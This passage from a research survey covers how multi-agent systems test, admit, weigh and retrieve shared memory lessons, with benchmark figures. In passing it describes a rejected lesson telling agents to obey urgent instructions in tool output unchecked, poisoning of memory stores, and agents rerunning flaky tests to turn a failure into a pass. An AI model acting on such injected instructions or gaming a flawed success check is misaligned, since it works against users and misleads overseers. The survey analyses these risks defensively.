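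- 8 tasks within the lesson's scope that differ from the original, to see whether it helps;
- 16 tasks chosen to expose misuse, such as ones just outside its scope or ones that look similar but need different behaviour;
- 16 old tasks that the agent already solves.

If Δ(*x*) is the score on task *x* with the lesson minus the score without it, the test calculates three numbers:

*G* = average of Δ(*x*) over the 8 tasks within scope

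*F* = share of the 16 misuse tasks on which Δ(*x*) < 0 or the expected effect is missing

*D* = average loss of score on the 16 old tasks, counting any gain as zero

The system admits the lesson if *G* ≥ 0.03, *F* ≤ 0.05 and *D* ≤ 0.01. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so the limit on *F* allows no failures. If the lesson helps but fails on tasks that a narrower condition would exclude, the system narrows the condition once and repeats the test with a new selection of tasks. Otherwise, it rejects the lesson.

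One lesson was to edit an existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". It raised scores within its scope by 10.4 points, but the agent failed 3 of the 16 misuse tasks, which included requests to create a second event. The system limited the lesson to requests to change an event's time when exactly one event matched. The gain fell to 7.6 points, but the failures disappeared and the system admitted the lesson. The system rejected another lesson, which was to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. That lesson also helped on some tasks, but the agent failed 5 of the 16 misuse tasks when using it, and no narrower condition separated the failures from the successes.

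In one experiment, the system admitted 104 of 380 lessons. It rejected 101 others that had met the requirement for *G* and that a test using only similar tasks would have admitted. These 101 lessons had an average failure rate of 22.8% on misuse tasks, compared with 1.3% for the admitted lessons.

When the researchers removed the misuse tasks from the test, the share of admitted lessons that later caused damage on other tasks rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Average completion on AppWorld changed much less, falling from 78.8% to 75.8%, so a developer who watched only the overall success rate could overlook most of the harmful lessons.

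Passing 16 tasks is fairly weak evidence that a lesson is safe. A lesson that goes wrong on one in ten tasks has a 19% chance of passing all 16. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 tasks without a failure. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter version of the test that allows for this uncertainty, but the default version uses the raw rates. The guarantee covers only the kinds of task that the test generator produces, so it doesn't protect against misuse that the generator never tries.

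The test also takes many runs. Trying forty tasks with and without the lesson takes 80 runs, or 40 if the results without it are already available, and the system can propose up to three lessons after each task. Choosing the misuse tasks to suit the lesson reduces the number of runs needed. With only eight tasks, this method found about twice as many bad lessons as random selection did.

### A belief that changes with evidence

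Admission turns a test result into a single yes or no, although a lesson may help on some tasks and not others. In *Memory as Belief*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead give each memory a probability of helping with the current task. They represent this unknown probability, *v*, with a Beta distribution:

*v* ~ Beta(*α*, *β*), with mean *α* / (*α* + *β*)

The numbers *α* and *β* act like counts of favourable and unfavourable evidence. With no evidence, both are 1, and every value of *v* is equally likely. In the textbook method, each success adds one to *α* and each failure adds one to *β*. A memory with one success in one attempt then has a mean of 0.67, while one with 97 successes in 100 has a mean of 0.96 and a much narrower spread. The first memory would rank higher on plain success rate, at 100% against 97%.

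The researchers' system, BEAM, predicts *α* and *β* with a small trained addition to a language model instead of keeping such counts. The addition takes the task and the memory as input, so the same memory can have a different probability for each task. BEAM draws a random value from each memory's distribution and retrieves the memories with the highest values. Memories with little evidence have a wide spread, so their values are sometimes high enough to be retrieved.

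After the task, the agent repeats it several times, leaving out a different memory each time. Let *R* be 1 if the original run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let *R*₋ᵢ be the result without memory *i*. BEAM turns these results into a target *y* for each memory:

*A*ᵢ = *R* − *R*₋ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = *λ*(1 + *A*ᵢ)/2 + (1 − *λ*)(*R* + *R̄*ᵢ)/2

*R̄*ᵢ is the average result of the repeats that kept memory *i*, and *λ* sets the balance between the two parts. The main part of the update then trains the predictor to reduce this error:

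error = (*y*ᵢ − predicted mean)² + *c* × predicted variance

The constant *c* controls how strongly training favours confident predictions. Other terms train the predictor to rank memories by *A* and to limit confidence that the evidence doesn't support.

The second part of *y* partly brings back the problem with easy tasks. Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and a memory makes no difference. Then *y* is 0.75 for an easy task where every run succeeds, but 0.25 for a hard task where every run fails. This matters less when BEAM chooses among memories for one task, because they all get the same advantage. It would matter more if a developer admitted lessons to a shared store only when their predicted probability passed a threshold.

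Duplicates can also distort the results. *MemCredit* points out that when two memories contain the same necessary fact, removing either one may change nothing. Both then look useless, but deleting both would lose the fact.

Averaged over five benchmarks of reasoning and programming, BEAM scored 53.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 48.2% without memory and 49.5% for the best other memory system. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the scores were 54.6%, 48.6% and 52.1%. In a further comparison on three benchmarks, accuracy fell on all three when BEAM chose memories by similarity alone. It also fell when the researchers tested each memory by itself instead of removing it from the full set, which suggests that combinations of memories matter. BEAM also combines the retrieved memories into a new note for each task. Removing that step lowered accuracy, so not all of the gain comes from the probabilities.

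The method needs an extra run for each memory in the prompt, on every task it learns from, and a reliable way to score the result. It also adds new lessons to the store before testing them, so agents try them on real tasks. A shared store could avoid this by testing new lessons on practice tasks first.

### Checking a lesson against the environment

Some lessons contain claims that an agent can simply look up. *Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a curator, a separate agent that writes memory after each task. The curator reads the run and its grade and proposes a lesson. It then probes the environment with read-only tools, for example by looking for counterexamples, examining data that the original agent never opened, or checking whether an old entry is still correct. Finally, it saves, narrows or drops the lesson. The agents that do the tasks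 need no new tools.

The researchers tested the method on 40 questions about a database. Agents had to work out its structure, which changed without notice after question 20. The table gives averages over five runs with GPT-5.4, with 95% confidence intervals for the first column.

| Memory | Correct answers | Queries per question | Cost of answering 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% ± 4 | 8.8 | $3.38 |
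| From runs alone | 70% ± 16 | 5.6 | $1.99 |
| From runs and probing | 73% ± 5 | 4.7 | $1.68 |

Ordinary memory accounts for 31 of the 34 points in the rise from 39% to 73% that the paper's abstract highlights, and the remaining three points could easily be chance. Probing also did better in other tests, but the results are not conclusive. When the database stayed the same, probing raised the average reward, which is higher for correct answers and fewer queries, from 0.673 to 0.748 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.696 to 0.721 with Claude Opus 4.7. On consulting tasks, it improved on ordinary memory in five of six document collections, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

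The entries show more clearly what probing can add. Without it, the curator wrote that one way of calculating an average price was wrong and that the right way must use a different price field or different rows. With probing, it named the tables to join, the filters to apply and the correct price column. After the database changed, another entry written without probing still used a table's old name, while the probed version had the new one. In one matched case, agents had to count office products that had reviews but no listed attributes. The agent whose memory was built without probing needed nine queries to find the answer, and the one with probed memory needed two.

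The costs in the table leave out the curator's work. Probing saved 31 cents over 40 questions compared with ordinary memory, a saving that may not cover the cost of the extra checks. It would be more likely to cover them if many agents used the same entries, because the curator checks each entry only once.

Read-only tools can't test a lesson about an action that changes something. In the online shop, a curator could learn from the log that the database takes forty seconds to start, but it would have to upload some prices to find out whether simultaneous uploads cause conflicts.

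A correct lesson may also fail to help. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports a pilot in which agents had the right fact in their prompts but failed to act on it 45% to 53% of the time. Probing can't detect this failure because it never runs an agent with the finished lesson.

### Without a reliable label or a safe place to test

The choice of test often depends on what a developer has available.

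| Test | Extra work | Reliable outcome label | Repeatable environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial period | Almost none | Needed | Not needed |
| Falsification | 40 to 80 runs per lesson | Needed | Needed |
| Belief with repeated runs | One run per memory on each task | Needed | Needed |
| Probing | Lookups for each lesson | Not needed for facts it can look up | Not needed, but requires read access |

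Agents often can't safely repeat an action, such as sending a payment. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) notes that trying an alternative can also change the state that a fair comparison depends on. Its system tests alternatives from a copied or reset state. If no copy exists but outcome labels are reliable, a developer can still run a fair trial by giving the lesson to agents on a random half of the tasks it applies to. The two halves will be similarly difficult on average, the same reasoning Behnam and Wang use for their reserved places. Because the agents are doing real work, this trial is suitable only when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse.

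An unreliable label is more dangerous because it can make even a paired test favour a harmful lesson. Agent B's fault made the checkout tests fail about half the time. Following A's advice to rerun them after a failure raises an agent's chance of a pass from about 50% to 75%. If a pass counts as success, the paired test shows a gain of about 25 points from the lesson while the shop charges customers the wrong prices. A verifier that checked the discounts would reveal the harm.

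A language model's judgment is a poor substitute for the verifier. When Tang and colleagues relied on it instead, the share of admitted lessons that caused damage rose from 3.6% to 9.4%, almost as high as without the misuse tasks. Their normal procedure leaves out any task that the verifier can't score consistently. This avoids false results but leaves some lessons with too few tasks for a test.

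Without a reliable label or a safe copy of the environment, a curator can test a lesson only by probing, which works only for claims the curator can look up. A developer can keep other lessons private or ask a person to review them. Many stores instead use indirect evidence, such as how many agents support a lesson or what kind of source it came from.

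## Weighing agreement between agents

When developers can't test a lesson, they may be tempted to rely on agreement between agents. If three agents report that the online shop's evening stock count locks the prices, the claim looks stronger than if only one had, but how much stronger depends on how the agents came to agree.

### Three reports, one observation

Say the developer starts with a 20% probability that the claim is true, which is odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Say also that an agent is three times as likely to make this report if the claim is true as if it is false. That factor is the report's likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it once for each independent report:

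three independent reports: 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, a probability of 6.75/7.75 ≈ 0.87

Now suppose the second and third agents never uploaded prices in the evening. They read the first agent's entry and repeated it. They would have done so whether or not the claim was true, so each of their reports has a likelihood ratio of 1:

one report and two copies: 0.25 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 0.75, a probability of 0.75/1.75 ≈ 0.43

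The store holds the same three entries in both cases. In the second case, the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

Reports can also be partly dependent, as when three agents summarise the same log and each summary may add its own errors. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much weight three agreeing reports from one source should carry when each report is right 65% of the time. The correlation δ between the reports' errors runs from 0, when they err independently, to 1, when the reports are exact copies. The last column applies the weights to a claim that starts at 50%.

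| Correlation δ | Worth in independent reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

### The same mistake from separate runs

Agents can also agree on a falsehood without any copying. Agents built on the same model may misread separate runs in the same way, as may have happened with the pagination rule. Their lineage would accurately show different origins.

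*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

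A formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into an effective number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

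Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included sentences on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. The formula is also approximate for yes-or-no claims. For three reports with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 1.88 independent reports, while the exact calculation by Shao and colleagues gives 1.70.

Using different models makes their errors somewhat less correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of two judges that differed only in their random training seed correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, while the average across different models was 0.24. Asking one model again helps less than it seems to. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered trivia questions three more times, and for four of its nine original errors, all three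 new answers supported the wrong answer. The same happened for two of a Claude Sonnet model's eight errors.

Different models can also fail together because they read the same faulty input. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) cites a corrupted search index, shared monitoring data and a common tool as examples. If the shop's monitoring tool recorded times in the wrong time zone, agents using three unrelated models could all blame the evening stock count.

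### Detecting copies

Database researchers faced the copying problem earlier, because websites often copy facts from one another without saying so. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, developed copy-aware truth discovery, which jointly estimates which sources copy and which facts are true. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer.

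Suppose each source is wrong with probability ε, there are *n* equally likely wrong answers, and a copier takes each answer from the other source with probability *c*. The probability that two sources give the same wrong answer is then:

if independent: ε²/*n*

if one copies the other: *c*ε + (1 − *c*)ε²/*n*

With ε = 0.2, *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.8, these probabilities are 0.0004 and about 0.16. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, while a shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2. Each disagreement divides the odds by five.

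The method then counts votes for each answer but discounts probable copies. It takes the sources one at a time, and source *S* adds a vote of:

*I*(*S*) = Π (1 − *c* × *P*(*S*, *S*₀))

The product runs over the sources *S*₀ already counted, and *P* is the probability that *S*₀ and the source being counted are connected. If three sources agree and each pair has a 40% probability of being connected, their votes are 1, 0.68 and 0.46, for a total of 2.14 instead of 3.

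Finding shared mistakes requires knowing which answers are wrong, so the method alternates between estimating copying and choosing answers until the choices stop changing. In the paper's example, five websites list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sites copied a third that has several errors. A majority vote gets three employers wrong. The method initially puts the probability of copying between the two remaining sites at 0.87, because they share three answers. The probability drops to 0.18 once those answers are chosen as correct. The method gets four employers right, and all five when it also gives more weight to accurate sites.

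Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookstores, checking the results against the covers of 100 books. Majority voting was right for 71% of those books and the copy-aware method for 83%. Also weighting the stores by accuracy raised this to 87%.

Copying is harder to detect in agent memory. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that looking for shared mistakes doesn't work when the copied source is a good one. Shared mistakes are also weaker evidence of copying among language models. If two models that make mistakes independently choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as in the multiple-choice tests, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 7 instead of 400. Two agents may also have only one or two claims in common, whereas the bookstores listed many of the same books.

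### Counting a common origin once

If the store records lineage, a program can use lineage collapse instead of inferring copying from mistakes. This method groups reports that derive from one another or share an origin, and counts each group once. The three entries about the stock count would count as one report if the second and third agents had copied the first. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) describes a less strict version, which weights each source by its reliability and gives it no extra influence when more entries derive from it.

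Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, extended the grouping to reports that share a prompt or a tool. They tested it on 120 candidate entries from their own project, 44% of which people had labelled unsafe to admit. Their system admitted 31 entries, one of them unsafe, and sent 83 to a person for review. It directly admitted only 45% of the safe entries. A simpler policy, which sent every candidate with related sources to a person, was about as safe, directly admitted 88% of the safe entries and required fewer reviews.

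A harder test used 133 candidate lessons from public runs of coding agents. Two reviewers found none safe to admit without a person's approval. They rejected all 11 that had passed an automatic check, which had wrongly counted things like standard test output as proof of the lesson. The team had picked these candidates as important or doubtful cases, so the result doesn't mean agents never produce safe lessons.

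A developer could instead tell the model that reads the reports to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on reports that shared a source label but had independent errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse on these reports, but it improved them when the reports were exact copies.

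Without such an instruction, models vary greatly in how much the independence of evidence affects their choices. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports and varied whether the evidence was independent. This shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one, although GPT-6 Sol always chose the source with the better record. A model may therefore not use the origin of each report even when the prompt lists it.

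### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested admission policies on a team of six agents working for six rounds. In their Correlated Promotion Benchmark, the agents receive short documents, read the shared store and propose claims for it, citing their sources. A policy can admit a claim, ask for more evidence, keep the claim private or abstain. Only admitted claims enter the store, where every agent can read them from the next round. The store logs all writes and retrievals. At the end, a separate reader that runs on the same model as the agents answers a question using only the store.

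In one scenario, an agent reads on a web page that a county board appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while another reads that the board chose Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a document from an official register confirms that Kyle was appointed. The researchers invented all the content, so they knew which claims were true and which sources were copies.

They ran 100 configurations with each of four models and compared eight policies:

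- Private only admits nothing, and share all admits everything.
- Majority vote admits a claim if a cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it.
- The model judge is a language model that reads the claim, its sources and the existing entries, then decides.
- The source-type gate, which the paper calls the governance rule, admits a claim if a recent authoritative source supports it and nothing contradicts it.
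- Three independence rules try to discount copies. One requires two groups of supporting sources after merging near-identical texts, another uses the method of Dong and colleagues, and another sends related evidence to review, as in the simpler policy that Qi and colleagues tested.

The table shows the percentage of false claims, then of true claims, that each policy admitted. The independence rules gave identical results with every model except Claude, so the table shows only the rule that requires two groups.

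| Policy | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100.0 / 96.4 | 64.9 / 45.9 | 10.8 / 10.0 | 67.2 / 52.9 |
| Model judge | 100.0 / 100.0 | 98.8 / 97.5 | 32.5 / 32.3 | 47.3 / 43.5 |
| Source-type gate | 16.1 / 48.1 | 14.5 / 46.3 | 13.7 / 13.3 | 12.0 / 34.8 |
| Independence rule | 30.6 / 12.7 | 25.8 / 12.3 | 11.9 / 5.1 | 25.0 / 10.8 |

The next table shows the effect on the reader. The first figure is false adoption, the percentage of configurations in which the reader gave the false answer. The second is how often the reader answered correctly, as a percentage of the configurations that had a correct answer.

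| Policy | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share all | 45 / 65 | 32 / 77 | 47 / 68 | 44 / 73 |
| Majority vote | 45 / 65 | 34 / 62 | 45 / 77 | 41 / 62 |
| Model judge | 45 / 65 | 33 / 68 | 22 / 78 | 19 / 40 |
| Source-type gate | 9 / 63 | 6 / 58 | 7 / 65 | 6 / 60 |
| Independence rule | 18 / 17 | 11 / 17 | 14 / 17 | 14 / 17 |

Li and colleagues also counted how often agents assigned to use the store read from it while it held a false claim. They call this count damage, though it measures exposure rather than harm. As a percentage of the damage when everything was shared, damage was 86% to 100% with majority voting, 47% to 99% or more with model judges, 24% to 29% with the independence rule and 11% to 15% with the source-type gate.

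Admission rates alone don't show how much damage a policy allows. With Llama, majority voting admitted only 11% of false claims, but damage was still 98%, because the agents kept repeating themselves and a single admitted copy was enough to expose the readers. When the policy was to share everything, Llama's agents proposed 735 false claims, compared with 56 to 81 for the other models. The name "majority voting" is also misleading, since one supporting source could be enough to admit a claim. The results therefore don't show how well a real vote among several agents would work.

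Qwen's judge admitted everything, and Gemma's admitted almost everything. Claude's judge more than halved false adoption, but correct answers also fell from 73% to 40%, so a large part of the improvement came from admitting less. Llama's judge did better, halving false adoption while raising correct answers from 68% to 78%.

The order in which agents worked could also change the store. Li and colleagues reversed the order of proposals in ten configurations, using a policy that shared every proposal. The number of true or false entries changed in all ten with Llama and in six with Gemma, but in none with Qwen. Because the policy rejected nothing, the differences came from what the agents wrote.

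### Why removing duplicates did not remove errors

Li and colleagues also tested Mem0, the memory software, as the shared store. Mem0 merges a new entry with an existing one when they overlap. When sharing was unrestricted, it merged 67% of Gemma's admitted claims and 86% of Llama's. False adoption hardly changed with Gemma, at 32%, and fell only from 47% to 41% with Llama, because merging still leaves one copy of a false claim, which is enough for a reader to adopt it.

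A-MemGuard, a defence against deliberately planted memories, checks whether a claim is consistent with its cited sources and with similar entries. It rejected none of the false claims with Qwen or Claude, 1% with Gemma and 18% with Llama. The false claims usually passed because the documents they came from supported them. With Claude, the check kept about half of all proposals private, but none of these was false.

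The independence rules are meant to separate repetition from evidence, but they admitted a smaller share of true claims than of false ones. In the 60 main configurations, they admitted no claims. Some of these scenarios gave a second agent independent support for a true claim, but the rules checked only the sources cited in a single proposal. An agent that had read one document could cite only one, so its proposal probably looked unsupported even when another agent had the second document.

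The true claims that these rules admitted came from 10 configurations in which one agent received two independent sources, and the false ones came from 20 configurations with reworded copies. The comparison between true and false claims therefore depends partly on how many configurations of each kind the researchers included. A rule that requires two sources still has a drawback, because it rejects true claims that have only one and ignores the evidence that source provides. In the stock-count example, one report raised the probability from 0.20 to 0.43, and a more reliable source would have raised it further.

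### Reworded copies and perfect lineage

To separate a claim's truth from the form of its evidence, the researchers gave one agent two sources for the same claim. The second source was a word-for-word copy, a reworded copy or an independent restatement. The table shows the percentage of configurations in which each policy admitted the claim when it was false and when it was true. Each figure covers 20 configurations, with Qwen and Claude combined.

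| Policy | Exact copy: false / true | Reworded copy: false / true | Independent: false / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 50 / 50 | 50 / 55 | 80 / 85 |
| Source-type gate | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 95 / 100 |
| Independence rule | 0 / 0 | 75 / 100 | 90 / 100 |
| Comparison by meaning | 0 / 0 | 10 / 15 | 95 / 95 |
| Lineage oracle | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 95 / 90 |

The independence rule rejected every exact copy but admitted most reworded ones, because their wording differed too much for it to merge them. When a language model checked whether each text implied the other, the same rule admitted only 10% of the false reworded copies.

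The lineage oracle applies the independence rule using the true record of which source copied which, a record no real policy had. It rejected all the copies, including copies of true claims. It also admitted 95% of the false claims that had an independent restatement. A perfect record of copying can show that two sources are separate, but separate sources can both be wrong, just as agents with the same model can make the same mistake from different runs.

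A record of which shared entries each claim relied on would also be hard to obtain in a real store. Agents in the benchmark were told to name any such entries, but in the main configurations, Qwen's agents named none for any of their 78 proposals. The log shows which entries an agent retrieved, but not which of them it restated.

### When a false claim looks official

The source-type gate had the best overall results, but those results depended on the labels. In most scenarios that included an official register document, it supported the true claim. The gate gave the reader the correct answer in 90% of the conflict scenarios but in none of the mixed ones, where a background fact came before a document that depended on it.

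Li and colleagues tested this weakness by changing the source label on reworded copies of false claims from web text to register document. The gate admitted none of the copies labeled as web text, and false adoption was zero. When the copies were labeled as official register documents, the gate admitted them in 35 of 40 configurations across the four models, and false adoption rose to 70%.

These configurations account for every false claim the gate admitted in the main comparison. Its low false-admission rates of 12% to 16% therefore depend on the researchers' choice to mislabel sources in 10 of every 100 configurations. Mislabelling could be more common in a store where agents supply their own labels. Software could instead set the label based on where the agent found the document, but an official document can also be mistaken or out of date.

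Combining several signals may work better than relying on one. In a separate test on 400 fixed cases, simple statistical models trained on labelled examples chose the right action about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best hand-written rule. The researchers defined the right action by a fixed rule that required two independent sources, so the trained models may partly have learned that rule.

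### What readers did with a false entry

When the store held one false claim and no competing true one, the reader repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of tests, depending on the model. It wasn't simply guessing, since it answered "unknown" in all 1,551 tests in which the policy had admitted nothing. But the instructions described the entries as "vetted beliefs" and told the reader to use nothing else. The reader had no other source, and the content was fictional, so it couldn't recognise the error from its training. The result therefore applies best to an agent that has to rely on the store. An agent that can check the register might behave differently.

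Readers gave false answers much less often when the store also held a competing true entry. With one false claim and at least one true one in the store, they gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests. In another 46 tests they gave both answers. Counting those too, the false answer appeared in 60% of tests with Qwen, 43% with Gemma, 33% with Llama and 16% with Claude. The protection was weaker when the store held three or more false entries and a true one, and readers gave the false answer in 42% of 24 such tests.

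All of these tests used scenarios like the county board one, in which an official document later confirmed the truth. That document may have helped the reader choose between conflicting entries, so two equally authoritative entries might offer less protection. Still, consolidation that keeps only the latest of two conflicting entries could remove the one that would have alerted the reader.

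## Retrieving shared knowledge and checking it before acting

Even a careful admission policy lets some wrong entries into a shared store, and an agent can retrieve a correct entry that doesn't fit its task. Developers therefore also have to decide how much of the store an agent reads, in what form, and when it should check an entry before acting on it.

The simplest option is to put every entry in the prompt so the agent can't miss any. But the prompt grows with the store, and Jayaram and colleagues found that the best amount of memory depends on the model. A program can instead select entries, either once from the task description or repeatedly as the work proceeds.

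The entries can be raw runs or lessons, and coding agents seem to use only part of either. *REM* (2026) reports that agents referred to about a quarter of the identifiers (names in code, such as function names) in a raw run and half of those in a written summary. Recalling past experience alone did not change the number of problems solved, even when an oracle supplied the right experience. The same memory helped agents of middling ability and hurt the strongest ones. An entry's value therefore depends on both its relevance and what the agent needs at that moment.

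### Searching from the current step

Multi-Agent Transactive Memory, the store of whole runs that Kim and colleagues designed for an open population of agents, makes the agent's current situation part of the search. The system cuts each successful run into overlapping pieces. For every step *t*, it stores a key to search by and a value to return:

keyₜ = *f*(*x*, τₜ₋₅, …, τₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

valueₜ = (τₜ, …, τₜ₊₄)

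Here *f* is the embedding model, *x* is the task description and *o*ₜ is what the agent observed at step *t*. Each τ is one step, consisting of an observation and the action the agent took in response. The key describes the situation just before an action, and the value contains that action and the next four steps.

An agent that needs help builds its query in the same form as a key. For example, an agent that has just washed an apple and has to put it on a side table can retrieve what another agent did after washing something, without reading how that agent searched the kitchen earlier.

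At each step, a separate call to a language model, the retrieval planner, compares the agent's situation with the piece of knowledge the agent already has and starts a search only if the two no longer match. The program then finds the 20 pieces with the most similar keys, and a ranking model chooses one for the prompt.

### Learning which runs help

Kim and colleagues trained the ranking model on how much each piece helped, which they measured in four steps:

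1. An agent attempts a training task without retrieval and receives the score *s*_base.
2. The program picks a random step of that run, returns to it and retrieves 20 pieces.
3. The agent continues from that step five times, each time with a different piece (those ranked 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20).
4. Each piece receives a usefulness label, the score with the piece minus the score without it:

ℓ = *s*_with − *s*_base

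Both benchmarks score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so a label is 1, 0 or −1. The procedure produced 3,550 labels for ALFWorld and 290 for WebArena. Individual labels are noisy because each compares only one attempt with the piece to one without it. An irrelevant piece can get a 1 if the agent fails without it through bad luck and then succeeds with it.

The ranking model predicts usefulness from 44 features. Thirteen describe the producer (the agent that made the run), including its scores on eleven benchmarks. Another 23 measure how closely the piece matches the consumer's task and situation. One identifies the consumer, and the rest include the piece's length and its original similarity score.

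The researchers included the producer features so that the model could learn whose runs to trust, and the consumer's identity so that it could adapt its choice to each consumer. The consumer's identity can't have had that effect in SVMRank, the version that did best on ALFWorld. SVMRank multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. All 20 candidates have the same consumer, so its identity adds the same amount to each score and doesn't change their order.

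The producer features affected the order. On ALFWorld, the producer's score on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, had the largest weight. Scores on two other difficult benchmarks had negative weights, so the model didn't simply favour the strongest producers.

### Gains for weak and strong agents

The test used 34 consumer models, 274 ALFWorld tasks and 88 WebArena tasks. The table gives averages over five runs, with tasks assigned to models differently in each run.

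| Retrieval | ALFWorld: success | ALFWorld: steps | WebArena: success | WebArena: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 11.8 | 18.2% | 22.0 |
| By similarity | 55.1% | 11.2 | 20.5% | 20.3 |
| Ranked by a neural network | 58.6% | 11.0 | 20.5% | 19.9 |
| Ranked by LambdaMART | 57.2% | 10.8 | 18.2% | 20.4 |
| Ranked by SVMRank | 64.3% | 10.3 | 20.5% | 20.3 |

The best result on ALFWorld is 17 points above no retrieval, though it may be slightly inflated because the researchers compared three ranking models on the test tasks. On WebArena, the best gain was only two tasks out of 88, and there was no gain with LambdaMART, a ranking model built from decision trees. The agents still took fewer steps with LambdaMART than without retrieval, so a retrieved run can save steps without raising the success rate.

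ALFWorld is a favourable setting because its few task types recur. But when Kim and colleagues let the agents retrieve only runs of a different type, success was still 59.9%, compared with 64.6% when they could retrieve anything. The same restriction reduced success more on WebArena, from 29.8% to 19.1% on 47 tasks.

Runs from weaker producers seemed to help about as much as runs from stronger ones. To test whether weak agents benefit mainly from strong ones, the researchers took each consumer's success rate on tasks where it had retrieved a given producer's runs and subtracted its overall success rate without retrieval. This difference had almost no correlation with how much stronger the producer was (0.04 on ALFWorld with similarity search and 0.09 with SVMRank, neither statistically significant).

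However, the difference was positive for only 51% of pairs with similarity search and 61% with SVMRank. The difference also mixes the effect of a run with the difficulty of the task, as do the scores in CoMem's trial period.

Two models provide a cleaner comparison, because each attempted every task with and without similarity search.

| Model and benchmark | Success without retrieval | Success with retrieval | Change in tokens per solved task |
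|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, ALFWorld | 25.2% | 40.1% | −34% |
| Qwen3-32B, ALFWorld | 38.0% | 54.7% | −28% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, WebArena | 13.6% | 22.7% | −34% |
| Qwen3-32B, WebArena | 17.0% | 18.2% | −11% |

Both models improved and used fewer tokens per solved task, even though the retrieved text usually made the prompts longer. Neither is a strong model by 2026 standards, and the results from *REM* suggest that a leading model could improve less, or even perform worse.

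By contrast, Chang and colleagues found that memory from a larger model lowered a smaller model's score on a coding benchmark. One possible reason for the difference is that every agent in ALFWorld chooses from the same list of permitted actions, so any agent can carry out the steps another took.

A producer's influence also wasn't proportional to how much it had contributed. Three producers had supplied 98.6% of the pieces in the ALFWorld store, but the other 31 accounted for 32% of what agents retrieved. This helps when a small contributor's runs are good, but the system has no protection against a producer who deliberately adds harmful ones.

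### Lessons linked to their runs

Agents using this store see original steps but no lesson, whereas most stores provide lessons without the runs behind them. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, describe WikiTrace, which keeps both. For each run, it stores three linked layers:

- up to three insights, which are short lessons that give the advice, the conditions for using it and the ID of the source run;
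- a compilation, which is a language model's explanation of why the run succeeded or failed, with the observations that support it;
- the raw run, with the agent's reasoning, action and observation at every turn.

The system never merges, edits or deletes insights, so each one has a single source, but the store can contain duplicates and contradictions. At the start of a task, the agent receives every insight (141 in one ALFWorld example) and a list of the three past runs most similar to the task. The explanations and raw runs are in read-only files that the agent can search with ordinary terminal commands. On benchmarks that limit the number of moves, reading these files doesn't count as a move.

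The prompt asks the agent to consult an insight's source in these cases:

- The insight tells the agent what to do but not exactly how.
- The insight came from a failed run.
- Two insights disagree.
- An action has just failed.

The agent should look for the one fact that answers the question, such as the format of a command. The ALFWorld prompt also warns that the explanation of a failed run is a guess and often wrong, so the agent should treat only the recorded turns as certain. The prompt forbids replaying an old run, because that run started from a different state.

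### How memory makes agents fail

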